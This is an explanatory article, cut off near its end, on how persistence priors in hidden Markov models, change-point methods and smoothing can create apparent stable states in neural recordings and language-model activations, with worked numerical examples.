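# Do persistence priors reveal real structure or create it? Segments, states and smoothing in neuroscience and AI interpretability

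## What a persistence prior is and where a clean segment can come from

A persistence prior is an assumption, built into a method for analysing measurements over time, that a state or value is more likely to continue than to change from one step to the next. Neuroscientists rely on such assumptions when they divide recordings of brain activity into states. Researchers in AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, now apply several of the same tools to language models. These methods usually produce segments, which are unbroken stretches of time assigned to one state or level. Sometimes a segment marks something in the brain or the network that did last. But a method that favours continuation will tend to return long segments from almost any data, so a clean segment is weak evidence of lasting structure until someone has ruled out the method as its source.

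### The basic terms

A time series is a list of measurements in order, such as the number of times a neuron fires in each tenth of a second. Many methods explain the series by a latent state, an unobserved variable that the model infers from the measurements. The measurements are noisy and, according to *Uncovering ecological state dynamics with hidden Markov models* (2020), typically insufficient to determine the state precisely. The method therefore combines the measurements with a prior, which is the probability of a state before a measurement arrives. The likelihood is the probability of the measurement if that state holds. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling gives the posterior, the probability of the state given the measurement.

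Take an invented series of ten readings:

3, 4, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4, 6, 8, 7

Suppose the system has a low state, with readings around 3.5, and a high state, with readings around 6.5, both with normally distributed noise (standard deviation 1.5). The fourth reading, a 6, is then about 3.8 times as probable under the high state as under the low one. An analyst who starts from even odds gets a posterior of 0.79 for "high". But if the system was in the low state one step earlier, and states continue with probability 0.9, the prior for "high" falls to 0.1 and the posterior to 0.30, so the analyst would label the same reading "low".

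Language models produce time series too. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the network computes a vector of numbers for that token, called its activation. Each layer adds to a running sum, and the model predicts the next token from the final value. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to recover some property from activations, such as whether a sentence is angry. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that a probe reads the same running sum the model uses for its prediction, though possibly at an earlier layer. Probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still urges caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

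Many models also write a chain of thought, intermediate text that comes before the answer. (The researchers who popularised the term left open whether the network is actually reasoning, but their paper's title omits that caveat, as *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out.) Taking one activation per token, or one per sentence of a chain of thought, produces a series much like a recording from a group of neurons.

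### Why researchers want segments

A single measurement is a poor guide to the underlying state. If an analyst labels each of the ten invented readings by whether it exceeds 5, the series breaks into six segments, four of them only one step long, and few people would believe that all of those changes are real.

The other motive is readability. Brinkman, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks*, give an example from the taste area of the rat cortex, where nine neurons fire in seemingly erratic bursts. A model with hidden states turns their activity into a short sequence of firing patterns, and labels a moment only where the posterior for one state exceeds 0.8. Across the studies they review, such patterns typically last 0.3 to 3 seconds. A researcher can compare such a sequence with a taste, a choice or a mistake.

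In some problems, solid outside knowledge supports the assumption of persistence. In *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011) tried to work out who spoke when in 21 recorded meetings. They used a hidden Markov model (HMM), in which a hidden state switches at random between discrete values, each with its own distribution of measurements. Without an added bias towards staying in the same state, their model produced redundant speakers and switched rapidly between them. The bias was easy to justify because a turn rarely lasted less than half a second and people had labelled the true speakers, whereas nobody has comparable labels for the states of a cortex or a language model.

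*The Gaussian-linear hidden Markov model* argues more modestly that, for brain data, the model can be a compact and useful description even though discrete states may be a questionable assumption. That seems right, but it means that segment length is part of the description, and a claim about how long the brain stays in a state needs further evidence.

### The forms the assumption takes

An HMM encodes the persistence assumption in its self-transition probability, the chance p that a state continues at the next step. "Sticky" versions, such as the one from Fox and colleagues, add weight to this probability. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) does the same for conversations and states that the added weight encodes a belief that emotional regimes are "persistent rather than fleeting". Other accounts are less explicit. *Nonequilibrium physics of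 brain dynamics* (2025) favors HMMs over clustering, which ignores the order of the measurements, because HMMs make fewer "spurious transitions". Calling a transition spurious assumes that the true state did not change, which is the point at issue.

Change-point methods look for times when the statistics of a series shift abruptly, and many add a penalty to the error for each change point. Fitting a single flat level to the ten invented readings leaves a total squared error of 38. Fitting two levels, with a cut after the fifth reading, reduces the error to 18.4, and the best pair of cuts reduces it to 13.3. The method makes one cut if the penalty is 8 per cut and none if it is 25.

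Averaging is the least conspicuous form of persistence prior. An average over a window treats neighbouring readings as measurements of one underlying value, though "prior" is a loose word here because no probabilities are involved. Fox and colleagues averaged their audio over quarter-second blocks before applying the HMM. For language models, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes a probe whose running score is half the current token's score and half the previous running score. Five-reading averages of the invented series are 3.6, 4.4, 4.4, 5.2, 5.6 and 6.4, with no flicker left.

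A training loss can impose persistence even earlier. A contrastive loss trains a network to give similar outputs to some pairs of inputs and dissimilar outputs to others. If the similar pairs are neighbours in time, the outputs become smooth. Temporal sparse autoencoders, which break each activation into features (directions from a learned dictionary), apply this idea to those features. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this makes the temporal autoencoders' high-level features smooth by design. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) combine two forms of persistence prior. They train an encoder on pairs of adjacent sentences from a chain of thought, then fit a switching model whose theory assumes that states continue more often than chance. They also ran controls that relax each assumption. Without such controls,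 an analyst who receives only the encoder's output cannot tell how much of its smoothness came from training.

A method with all of this removed still makes assumptions. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that treating each time step as independent is itself a prior.

### Four sources of one segment

The methods agree on the ten invented readings. An HMM with p = 0.9 and the two states described above switches once, after the fifth reading. The change-point method with a penalty of 8 cuts at the same place, and the five-reading average crosses 5 there. But because the methods share an assumption, their agreement adds little evidence, and at least four different histories could have produced the cut.

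Most readers will first think of a switch, in which some variable inside the system held one value for five steps, then jumped to another and held that. The time of the jump and the length of the stay are then facts about the system, and it makes sense to ask what sustains the state and what ends it. If an experimenter briefly pushes the system from low to high, it should stay high for a while after the push stops.

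A steady climb of half a unit per step explains the readings just as well. The best straight line leaves a squared error of 17.6, compared with 18.4 for the two flat levels, and ten readings are too few to tell which explanation is right from a difference that small. If the quantity is climbing steadily, something in the system does persist, because each value is close to the one before. But the boundary is then only the point where the climb passes its midpoint, and there is no trigger to look for after reading five because no sudden change happened there.

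The persistence may instead lie in the input. Suppose the readings come from a language model processing a text that describes a quiet afternoon for five sentences and a house fire for the next five. A network that responded to each sentence separately and carried nothing forward would produce the same series. A monitor built on that score would be tracking the document, and replacing the sixth sentence with another quiet one should lower the reading at once.

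This possibility is harder to assess in language models, because a model can use all the earlier text whenever it processes a new token. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 two messages that differed in one word, which made a marriage sound either good or hard, and then continued with an identical sentence about a party. On the shared words, the emotion probe readings barely differed in early layers but still differed substantially in late layers. The late-layer signal therefore reflects more than the current word, but that alone does not show a stored mood, since the network may be using the earlier word again at each token.

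The team then looked for a probe that would track a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the emotion mattered at that moment. Their candidate did well on held-out examples similar to its training data, with accuracies from 39% to 83% against a chance level of about 7%. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the team suspected that the probe had fitted quirks of the training data. They allow that a lasting state might exist in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

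Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found something similar for facts in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They gave language models a list of objects in seven boxes, then instructions to add, remove or move objects, then a question about one box. At the last token before the answer, probes for the contents of the queried box reached nearly 90% accuracy on objects from the text, while probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%. The models appear to gather the relevant information when the question comes, without keeping a running record of all the boxes. Consistent answers over a long text are therefore poor evidence that a network holds a state from token to token.

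Brains are partly different. Brinkman and colleagues describe some states that a stimulus induces and others that arise spontaneously between tastes. A change of taste cannot explain the spontaneous states, although an animal always receives some kind of input.

The last possibility is that neither the system nor the input persisted and the method created the segment. This isn't the obvious explanation for the invented series, because only about one in sixty random orderings of its ten readings shows as strong a trend, up or down. But a researcher who scans several hundred neurons or probes and publishes the tidiest example will easily find a trend that strong. Smoothing adds to the problem because neighbouring five-reading averages share four readings, so they correlate at 0.8 even when the readings are independent.

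One check is to run the same analysis on a system that cannot have the state. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a network of the same design with randomised weights, and reports that for probing this comparison eliminates some false discoveries and substantially shrinks the effects in standard analyses. The random network still receives the same text, so if segments still appear, training did not create them, but the input, the method or both could have.

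These sources also mix. With a slow drift, the system supplies the persistence and the method supplies the edges.

### Correlated values and discrete states

Two claims often appear together in this literature. One is that a quantity is correlated over time, so its present value helps to predict the next. The other is that the system has discrete states that last. There is plenty of evidence for the first. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations for the preceding 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance in a language model's current activation. This strong dependence on context is compatible with a handful of lasting states, with a smooth path that never returns to the same point, or with text that stays on one subject.

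Inferring states from correlation is hard even with a lot of data. Diebold and Inoue (2001), in *Long Memory and Regime Switching*, compared economic models that jump at random between regimes with long-memory models, which have no regimes and in which correlation fades very slowly. They proved that the two are "easily confused", even as the series grows without limit, if only a small amount of switching occurs. A persistence prior favours such rare switches. Climate scientists have had the same argument over the Pacific Decadal Oscillation, an index of sea-surface temperature in the North Pacific. Its history looks like a series of regimes, but random noise correlated from year to year is an equally plausible model.

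Correlation between successive measurements can make an HMM inaccurate even when discrete states exist, because a basic HMM assumes that measurements within a state are independent. *The conditionally autoregressive hidden Markov model (CarHMM)* (2019), which presents a method for animal tracking, includes simulations with two true states and correlated measurements within each. The ordinary two-state HMM mislabelled about 40 to 45% of the time steps, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the data to choose the number of states does not solve the problem. According to *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017), when values drift within a state, the usual criteria may favour too many states because the extra ones absorb the drift.

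A system can also have discrete states that don't last. For example, it could jump between two sharply separate levels at every step, with no tendency to stay at either. Its readings would form two distinct clusters, which is good evidence that the states are discrete but no evidence that they last.

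## How a hidden Markov model produces long states

An HMM can describe both a system that jumps at every step and one that holds each level for an hour, depending on the self-transition probability, p. When p is high, a switch has a low prior probability, so the inferred sequence includes one only where the readings outweigh that prior. This trade-off produces long states, whose length depends on p, the noise and the number of states the analyst allows.

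### The parts of the model

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, build the HMM from the Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. The transition matrix lists the probability of moving from each current state (row) to each next state (column). In the earlier example of ten readings, both rows contain 0.9 for staying and 0.1 for switching. Each state also has its own distribution of readings, called the emission distribution. Finally, the model has a starting probability for each state, which is one half in the example.

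The model assumes that readings within a state are independent and that the chance of leaving the state is the same after one step as after a thousand. Real recordings often violate both assumptions.

### Two ways to recover the states

The forward-backward algorithm gives the probability of each state at each step. Its forward pass starts at the first reading and updates the probabilities one reading at a time, as in the earlier calculation for the fourth reading. At the seventh reading, a 4, the forward pass gives a probability of 0.32 for the high state. The backward pass starts from the end and calculates how well each state at a given step accounts for the later readings. The last three readings are 6, 8 and 7, so combining the two passes raises the probability of the high state at step seven to 0.77.

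Statisticians call this smoothing, and it removes flicker by using later readings to label earlier ones. Across the ten readings, the labels switch three times with the forward pass alone and once with both passes. A monitor that must act during a recording can use only the forward pass, so its states will look less stable than those in a published figure, even with the same model and the same p.

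The Viterbi algorithm instead finds the single most probable path through the states. Ten readings and two states allow 1,024 paths, but the algorithm doesn't need to score them all. At each step it keeps only the most probable path ending in each state, because a less probable path to the same state stays less probable whichever states follow. It returns one sequence and doesn't show how close the second-best path was in probability.

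### The cost of a brief visit

Suppose two paths agree everywhere except for d consecutive steps. The first stays in state A throughout, and the second moves to state B for those d steps and then returns. Each path makes d + 1 transitions over this stretch. For the first path they are all stays, with probability pᵈ⁺¹. The second path has two switches and d − 1 stays, with probability (1 − p)² pᵈ⁻¹. Dividing the first by the second gives (p/(1 − p))², and the natural logarithm of that is the prior cost of the visit:

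cost = 2 ln(p/(1 − p))

The length d cancels out, so the penalty is the same for a visit of one step as for a visit of fifty, but a long visit has more readings that can offset it. At p = 0.99 the penalty is 9.2 nats (a nat is a unit of evidence on the natural log scale, and 9.2 nats correspond to odds of about 9,800 to 1).

To see how long a visit has to be, let the two states produce normally distributed readings with means of +0.5 and −0.5 and a variance of 1. The log of the likelihood ratio between the states then equals the reading itself, so a real visit to the upper state supplies 0.5 nats per step on average. It takes about 18 steps to cover 9.2 nats, and the best path tends to erase real visits much shorter than that. Noise blurs the threshold. The readings from a real 10-step visit add up to more than 9.2 nats about 9% of the time, and those from a 30-step visit about 86% of the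 time. (The best path can also shift the edges of a visit slightly, which improves these odds a little.)

| p | Cost of a visit (nats) | Steps needed on average | Mean length of a real stay | Real stays too short to cover the cost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 10 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 100 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 1,000 | 3% |

The last two columns assume that the system switches at the rate the model uses, so even a correct model misses some real visits. When it misses one, it also joins the stays on either side into a single longer segment. Average durations from a best path therefore tend to be too long.

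How long a visit must last to appear in the decoded sequence depends on the noise as well as on p. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the evidence per step is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance. If the standard deviation of the noise doubles, each step supplies a quarter of the evidence, and a visit has to last four times as long to be detected. An analyst who applies the same p to a clean recording and a noisy one could find longer states in the noisy one for this reason alone.

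A segment at the very end of a recording needs only one switch, so its penalty is half as large. If K states share the switching probability equally, visiting a particular state adds 2 ln(K − 1) nats to the penalty, or 2.8 nats with five states.

### Fitting the model

If people have already labelled the states, fitting the model is mostly counting. Jurafsky and Martin's example is part-of-speech tagging, where researchers have texts with each word marked as a noun, a verb and so on. Many applications have no labels, so researchers must infer both the states and the parameters from the same data.

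The usual method is expectation-maximization (EM), which starts with a guess at the parameters. In the expectation step, the forward-backward algorithm computes the probability of each state at each step and of each pair of states at neighbouring steps. The maximization step treats these probabilities as fractional counts. The new p for a state is the expected number of stays divided by the expected number of transitions from that state, including stays. The new centre of its emission distribution is the average of the readings, weighted by the state's probability at each step. The two steps repeat, and no round makes the data less probable under the model, but EM can converge to a local maximum instead of the best solution overall.

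In the ten-reading example, the starting guess for p can change the result. A simplified fitting procedure counts transitions along the single best path and leaves the emission distributions fixed. If it starts at p = 0.9, the best path has one switch and eight stays, and p settles at 0.89. If it starts at p = 0.5, the best path follows each reading separately, with four stays in nine transitions, and p settles at 0.44. The joint probability of the path and readings is only about 1.5 times as high in the first solution as in the second. Longer series usually give a clearer answer, but analysts still use many starting points. In the simulations for *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle and colleagues used 150 for each model they fitted.

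### Fixed persistence and learned persistence

An analyst can impose persistence at two different places, and the effects are very unequal.

The first is decoding. If the analyst sets p to 0.99 and then looks for the most probable path, each visit to another state lowers the path's log probability by 9.2 nats relative to staying put. If real stays last 10 steps on average and each step adds 0.5 nats of evidence for the visited state, about 85% of stays are too short to offset this penalty. Collecting ten times as much data will not recover them.

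The analyst can also put a prior on the transition matrix, which the model then learns from the data. Such a prior works like pseudo-counts, which are imaginary transitions added to the real ones. Suppose the data contain 1,000 transitions out of a state, 800 of them self-transitions, so the probability of staying is p = 0.800. Adding 5 pseudo-counts for staying gives 805/1,005, or 0.801, and the penalty for a visit rises by about 0.01 nats. Raising p to 0.9 would take 1,000 pseudo-counts, and raising it to 0.99 would take 19,000. With only ten real transitions, eight of them stays, the same 5 pseudo-counts would move p from 0.80 to 0.87, so the prior matters for short recordings and rare states.

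Harrasse and colleagues varied a prior of this kind from 0 to 5 when they fitted states to chains of thought and found negligible change, as expected from the arithmetic for a state that occurs often. Their update formula, as printed, adds the same count to every transition, not just self-transitions. With five states, this would lower a self-transition probability of 0.800 to 0.785, slightly closer to equal chances for every transition.

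Removing the pseudo-counts therefore does not remove the persistence prior in the broader sense. The model still learns p and uses it to weigh each switch, and a p of 0.99 imposes the same 9.2-nat penalty whether an analyst set it or EM estimated it. A high estimate also does not prove that the system has states, because a two-state HMM also learns a high p from slow drift.

### How long a state lasts

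If the probability p of staying in a state is the same at every step, a stay lasts exactly k steps with probability (1 − p)pᵏ⁻¹. This is a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/(1 − p). The most likely length is always one step, even when p = 0.99 and the mean is 100.

One-step states are rare in the output of a fitted model because the best path removes them, as the earlier calculation shows. So a gap at the short end of a histogram of decoded durations is weak evidence that the system has a minimum duration.

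Some real durations are not geometric. Pohle and colleagues give the example of beaked whales, whose time spent foraging at the bottom of a deep dive follows a substantially different distribution. A hidden semi-Markov model can handle such cases. As Johnson and Willsky (2012) explain in *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, when the system enters a state, the model draws a random duration from that state's own distribution. The system stays there for that duration, then must move to a different state.

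The semi-Markov version takes more computation than an HMM. For T steps and N states, each pass needs on the order of T²N + TN² operations, compared with TN² for an HMM. With 10,000 steps and five states, that is about 2,000 times as many. Capping durations at 100 steps reduces the ratio to about 21. Johnson and Willsky found that their method needs far fewer passes in total, which makes up for the extra computation in each.

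A duration distribution is also a stronger persistence prior than p. If it gives zero probability to stays under ten steps, the model cannot return one, whatever the data. Excluding short stays is reasonable when knowledge of the durations comes from outside the data, as with the known running times of household appliances in Johnson and Willsky's work on electricity use, but it is circular when the durations are the finding.

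Fox and colleagues knew the true speaking turns in the meetings they studied. A geometric distribution fitted the turn lengths reasonably well, so they kept the simpler Markov form. They also set a minimum turn of half a second by tying two consecutive quarter-second blocks to each hidden state.

### The sticky HDP-HMM

Fox and colleagues did not know how many people would speak at a meeting, so they started from the hierarchical Dirichlet process HMM (HDP-HMM), which allows unlimited states but gives most of them almost no weight. The weights are like pieces of a stick of length one. The first state gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what is left, and so on. Each row of the transition matrix varies around these shared weights, β, and a number α controls how closely the rows follow them.

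Nothing in this construction distinguishes staying from moving. If a state has a shared weight of 0.2, then 0.2 is also its expected self-transition probability. The sticky version adds an extra weight, κ, to staying, so that the expected self-transition probability of state j becomes

(αβⱼ + κ)/(α + κ)

With βⱼ = 0.2 and α = 1, increasing κ from 0 to 9 raises the expected probability of staying in state j from 0.2 to 0.92. The model learns the proportion κ/(α + κ) from the data, along with its other parameters.

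Because the model learns the stickiness, it can learn a low value. Fox and colleagues simulated a system with four states and a true self-transition probability of 0.4. The sticky model inferred low stickiness and followed the rapid switching about as well as the original model did. But for the meetings, they used a much stronger prior, with κ/(α + κ) centred on 0.99.

The diarization error rate, which roughly measures the share of time with a wrong speaker label, was about 19% for the sticky model and 24% for the original. A longer run on one difficult meeting lowered the sticky model's error to 17.8%. A model that ignored the order of the audio blocks had an error of 73%, so using their order gave by far the biggest gain. Using a flexible mixture for each speaker's emissions, instead of a single normal distribution, gave the next biggest gain. With single normal distributions, the error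 was 35% with stickiness and 37% without, so stickiness helped more when the emissions were flexible enough to fit a voice.

Johnson and Willsky point out that durations are still geometric and that one κ serves every state, so the prior cannot express that some states last longer than others. A comparison with an ordinary HMM also changes both the stickiness and whether the number of states is open. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* credits any improvement over its baseline to the two jointly, so the effect of stickiness alone is unknown.

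### How many states

For most HMMs, the analyst must set the number of states in advance. Analysts usually fit several versions and compare them with an information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises parameters. The penalty for each parameter is 2 in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the natural logarithm of the number of observations in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), or 8.5 for 5,000 observations. *Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection* (2023) lists seven such criteria and notes that using different ones often leads to different choices from the same set of models.

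The more fundamental problem is that these criteria all compare candidate models, and every candidate may be wrong. Pohle and colleagues simulated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations for each of several two-state systems and fitted ordinary HMMs with two to five states. Their third criterion, the integrated completed likelihood (ICL), also favours states whose emissions do not overlap. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each criterion selected two states.

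| Feature that the fitted models left out | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 100 | 100 |
| Outliers in 0.5% of the data | 0 | 30 | 58 |
| Heavy-tailed emissions in one state | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Non-geometric durations in one state | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Levels that drift within a state | 0 | 5 | 100 |

BIC reliably selects the right number of states when the model is correct, but rarely does so when the model is wrong. With 5,000 observations, a third state in these models adds six parameters, so it has to improve the log-likelihood by about 26 nats, or 0.005 nats per observation. Compensating for almost any misfit improves it by more than that. More data makes the problem worse, because this improvement grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number.

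ICL favors models with clearly separated states, so it can miss real states that overlap, even though it seems to solve the problem here. For example, an animal may move in very similar ways when resting and when foraging. In further simulations by Pohle and colleagues, ICL does much worse than BIC for this reason.

These extra states also change how long states seem to last. Suppose a state continues with probability 0.9 and its readings come from an equal mixture of two normal distributions. A model that allows only one normal distribution per state can fit these readings perfectly by using two states, one for each distribution. The model switches back and forth between them while the real state continues, so each has a self-transition probability of 0.45 and lasts 1.8 steps on average, compared with 10 for the real state.

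Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal rule will reliably give sensible numbers of states. They recommend using the criteria as a guide, checking where the model misfits, and often choosing a model with fewer, interpretable states over the one with the best (lowest) score. Giving each state a more flexible emission distribution addresses the cause directly. *Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number of regimes in Hidden Markov Models?* (2023) notes that the model with the lowest score is not necessarily correct, and compares the criteria with tests of whether a model fits at all.

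### Duplicate states

Harrasse and colleagues prove in an appendix that extra states can lower measured persistence even when the emissions are exactly right. They start with the true model and replace one state with several copies that have identical emissions. They split the probability of entering the old state among the copies, and have the system move between copies whenever it would previously have stayed in the old state. The probability of any series of readings is unchanged because the copies have the same emissions, but each move between copies now counts as a switch.

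Splitting a state into copies lowers measured persistence by the share of time spent in the original state, times its self-transition probability, times the chance that a stay becomes a move between copies. For example, two states might each occupy half the time and have a self-transition probability of 0.9. If one is split into two equal copies, with the copy chosen at random at every step, measured persistence falls by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, from 0.9 to 0.675. The mean segment shrinks from 10 steps to about 3, but the fit does not change.

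Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the data cannot determine persistence once a model has too many states, and they expect persistence to fall sharply when the number of states first exceeds the true number. The theorem proves that such solutions exist, but not that EM will converge to one. An exact duplicate state would fail BIC because it adds parameters without improving the fit. In practice, the risk comes from fixing the number of states too high, or from an extra state that passes BIC because it also reduces a misfit.

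Duplicates also help explain why stickiness could matter for Fox and colleagues even though a few pseudo-counts barely change a well-measured p. When several solutions fit equally well, even a weak prior can determine which one is chosen. On their meeting recordings, the original model almost always reached a higher likelihood than the sticky one, because it cut the audio into more pieces and fitted each piece more closely. Fox and colleagues could tell that the extra pieces were mistakes only by comparing them with the true speaker labels.

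A sticky prior does not remove duplicate states, however. It favours duplicates that rarely switch between each other, which removes the flicker but can lead to a different error, in which the model labels a return to an old state as a new state. Fox and colleagues saw this in simulations with one of their fitting algorithms, which split separate visits to the same true state into different states. Each segment was long and clean, but the number of states was wrong. When the duplicates are exact, merging states with matching emissions before counting them or measuring how long they last corrects both errors.

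## How change-point methods find steps in gradual change

A hidden Markov model lets a system return to an earlier state, so the analyst has to decide how many states there are. Change-point methods avoid that decision by cutting the series into segments and fitting each one separately, usually with a flat level, whether or not the same level has occurred before. The number of cuts depends on the penalty the method applies to each one. This works well when the true level stays constant between jumps. When the level climbs steadily, the method returns a series of steps, and a short calculation gives the number of steps.

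### The objective and the search

The usual method chooses the segmentation with the lowest total cost:

cost = total misfit within segments + β × number of segments

The misfit is the squared distance of each reading from its segment's average, divided by the noise variance. A common value for the penalty β is 2 ln N, where N is the number of readings. This follows from BIC, which adds ln N for each parameter, because a segment has two parameters, its level and its starting point. With 1,000 readings, the penalty is 13.8. For the ten invented readings, the same rule gives a penalty of 10.4 in the original units, which again produces a single cut.

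A series of 1,000 readings has 2⁹⁹⁹ possible segmentations. Like the Viterbi algorithm, PELT (pruned exact linear time) finds the best one by storing partial results. For each reading, it stores the lowest total of misfit and penalties for segmenting everything up to that point. Suppose the best segmentation of the first 500 readings ends with a segment from 430 to 500. Its total is the stored total up to 429, plus the misfit of the last segment, plus β. PELT tries every possible start for the last segment and keeps the one with the lowest total. It permanently drops a start if the stored total just before it, plus the misfit from there to the current reading, exceeds the lowest total up to the current reading, because cutting at the current reading will always give a total at least as low.

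Binary segmentation is simpler. It makes the best single cut, then does the same within each piece, and stops when no cut lowers the misfit by more than β. It never moves earlier cuts.

With a penalty of 13.8, either algorithm will usually find no change points in a series of independent noise around a constant level, but the penalty gives less protection against false change points when the level drifts.

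### A straight ramp becomes six steps

Take a noiseless ramp that rises by a total of H over N readings, and cut it into m equal pieces. Each piece has N/m readings and rises by H/m. Values spread evenly over a range r have a variance of r²/12, so the total misfit is NH²/(12m²) and the total cost is

NH²/(12m²) + βm

Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest number of segments:

m = (NH²/(6β))^(1/3)

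With N = 1,000, β = 13.8 and a rise of four noise standard deviations, m is 5.8. The best whole number of segments is six, with a penalized error of 120, compared with 1,347 for a single flat level. Each segment lasts about 167 readings, and each step is two thirds of a noise standard deviation high. In a figure, the fit would look like a system passing through six stable levels.

Binary segmentation divides the same ramp into eight segments instead of six. Halving a piece of length L that rises by r lowers the misfit by Lr²/16. The first cut therefore lowers it by 1,000, the next two by 125 each, and the next four by 15.6 each, which is still more than 13.8. The eight-segment and six-segment results share only the middle cut.

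More data makes the problem worse, as it does with surplus states in an HMM. The table uses β = 2 ln N and gives the size of each rise as a multiple of the noise standard deviation.

| Readings | β | Smallest total rise that produces a cut | Segments for a rise of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.21 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 0.47 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 0.17 | 11 |

Raising the penalty β is a poor remedy. The method leaves the ramp of 1,000 readings unsplit only if β exceeds 1,000, about 72 times the usual value. At that setting, it would also miss a real jump of up to two noise standard deviations in the middle of the recording.

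A better remedy is to let segments slope. One sloping segment fits the ramp perfectly and, with a penalty of ln N for each of its three parameters, lowers the objective from 120 to 20.7. The analyst can therefore easily distinguish this ramp from a staircase, provided the candidate models include a ramp. Neuroscientists have argued at length over the same choice between ramps and steps for single neurons, where the data are much noisier. Sloping segments cause a similar problem, though, because they fit a smooth curve as a series of straight lines with false corners between them.

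### Total-variation denoising

Total-variation denoising penalises the size of the changes rather than their number. It finds the cleaned series x that minimises half the squared misfit plus λ times the sum of |xₜ₊₁ − xₜ|, the absolute differences between neighbouring values.

The penalty produces flat stretches because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. With only two readings that differ by d, the cleaned values differ by d − 2λ if d is larger than 2λ and by exactly zero otherwise, so a whole range of data gives a perfectly flat result. If the penalty is instead λ times the squared difference, the cleaned values differ by d/(1 + 4λ), which is smaller than d but reaches zero only when d is zero.

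On a noiseless ramp, this method does better than PELT. The penalty for a steady climb is λ times its total height, whether the climb is smooth or stepped, so a staircase does not lower the penalty. With λ = 10 and the ramp of 1,000 readings, the method flattens about 71 readings at each end and leaves the slope between them unchanged.

On a noisy ramp, however, the output goes flat for stretches and then jumps. Wherever the output rises at several steps in a row, it has to pass exactly through the readings in between. The ramp climbs by only 0.004 noise standard deviations per step, so almost half of the noisy readings are lower than the one before, and the output cannot keep rising through them. An analyst who tests the method only on clean ramps would not see these jumps.

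### Detecting changes during a recording

PELT needs the whole series, whereas Bayesian online change-point detection processes one reading at a time. It keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of readings since the last change. With each new reading, the run length either grows by one or resets to zero. The prior probability of a reset is the hazard rate, h. The method then gives more probability to run lengths that predicted the new reading well.

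A constant hazard rate h implies the same geometric durations as an HMM, with h in place of 1 − p. Each change carries a penalty of ln((1 − h)/h) nats, which is 6.9 nats at h = 0.001, or one expected change per 1,000 steps. One nat equals two units of the misfit used above, so this penalty is equivalent to β = 13.8 (the method adds a further penalty for not knowing the new level). An analyst could therefore choose a hazard rate that seems cautious, expecting one change per recording, and still detect several changes in a ramp.

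Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, note that classical methods typically require an explicit change-point prior. They show that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to handle changes without being given one. They trained small transformers on sequences of 30 examples whose underlying rule changed once, somewhere between the 10th and 20th example. In tests with the change at the 12th, the networks predicted about as well as a Bayesian baseline that weighs every possible time of change. Before the change, they did worse than networks that had received its exact time, because their predictions already allowed for a possible change. A sudden shift in a network's predictions could therefore come from a change-point prior the network learned in training, as well as from one in the analyst's software.

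### Breaks in random walks

In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The series wanders far from its starting point, but nothing special happens at any moment. Many economic series behave this way, so economists have studied change-point methods on random walks since the 1990s.

Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995), in *Spurious Break*, analysed a standard estimator of the date of a break. It converges on the true date under very general conditions, as long as the series is not of the random-walk type. With a random-walk type of series, the analyst can estimate a break near the middle when there is none. Bai (1998) proves this tendency mathematically in *A Note on Spurious Break*.

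A rough calculation shows why the middle is favoured. The expected misfit of a random walk around its own average grows with the square of its length. Cutting the walk a fraction f of the way through therefore leaves, on average, f² + (1 − f)² of the original misfit. This is smallest at f = ½, where half the misfit remains. If the analyst estimates the noise variance from the data, as is usual, halving the misfit of 1,000 readings improves the BIC fit term by about 690 and adds a penalty of 13.8. Individual walks vary, and the best cut is often some way from the centre.

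Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996) show in *Spurious number of breaks* that an analyst who chooses the number of breaks with the Schwarz-Bayesian criterion (BIC) will infer many breaks in a random walk that has none. Diebold and Inoue describe the opposite error, in which a few real regime switches can be mistaken for long memory, a slow, continuous dependence.

### Text with known boundaries

Change-point methods look much better when the data contain real boundaries. In *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took human-written documents, had language models rewrite part of each one, and tried to find the boundaries between human and machine text. They gave every sentence a score that tends to be higher for machine-written text, which turned each document into a time series.

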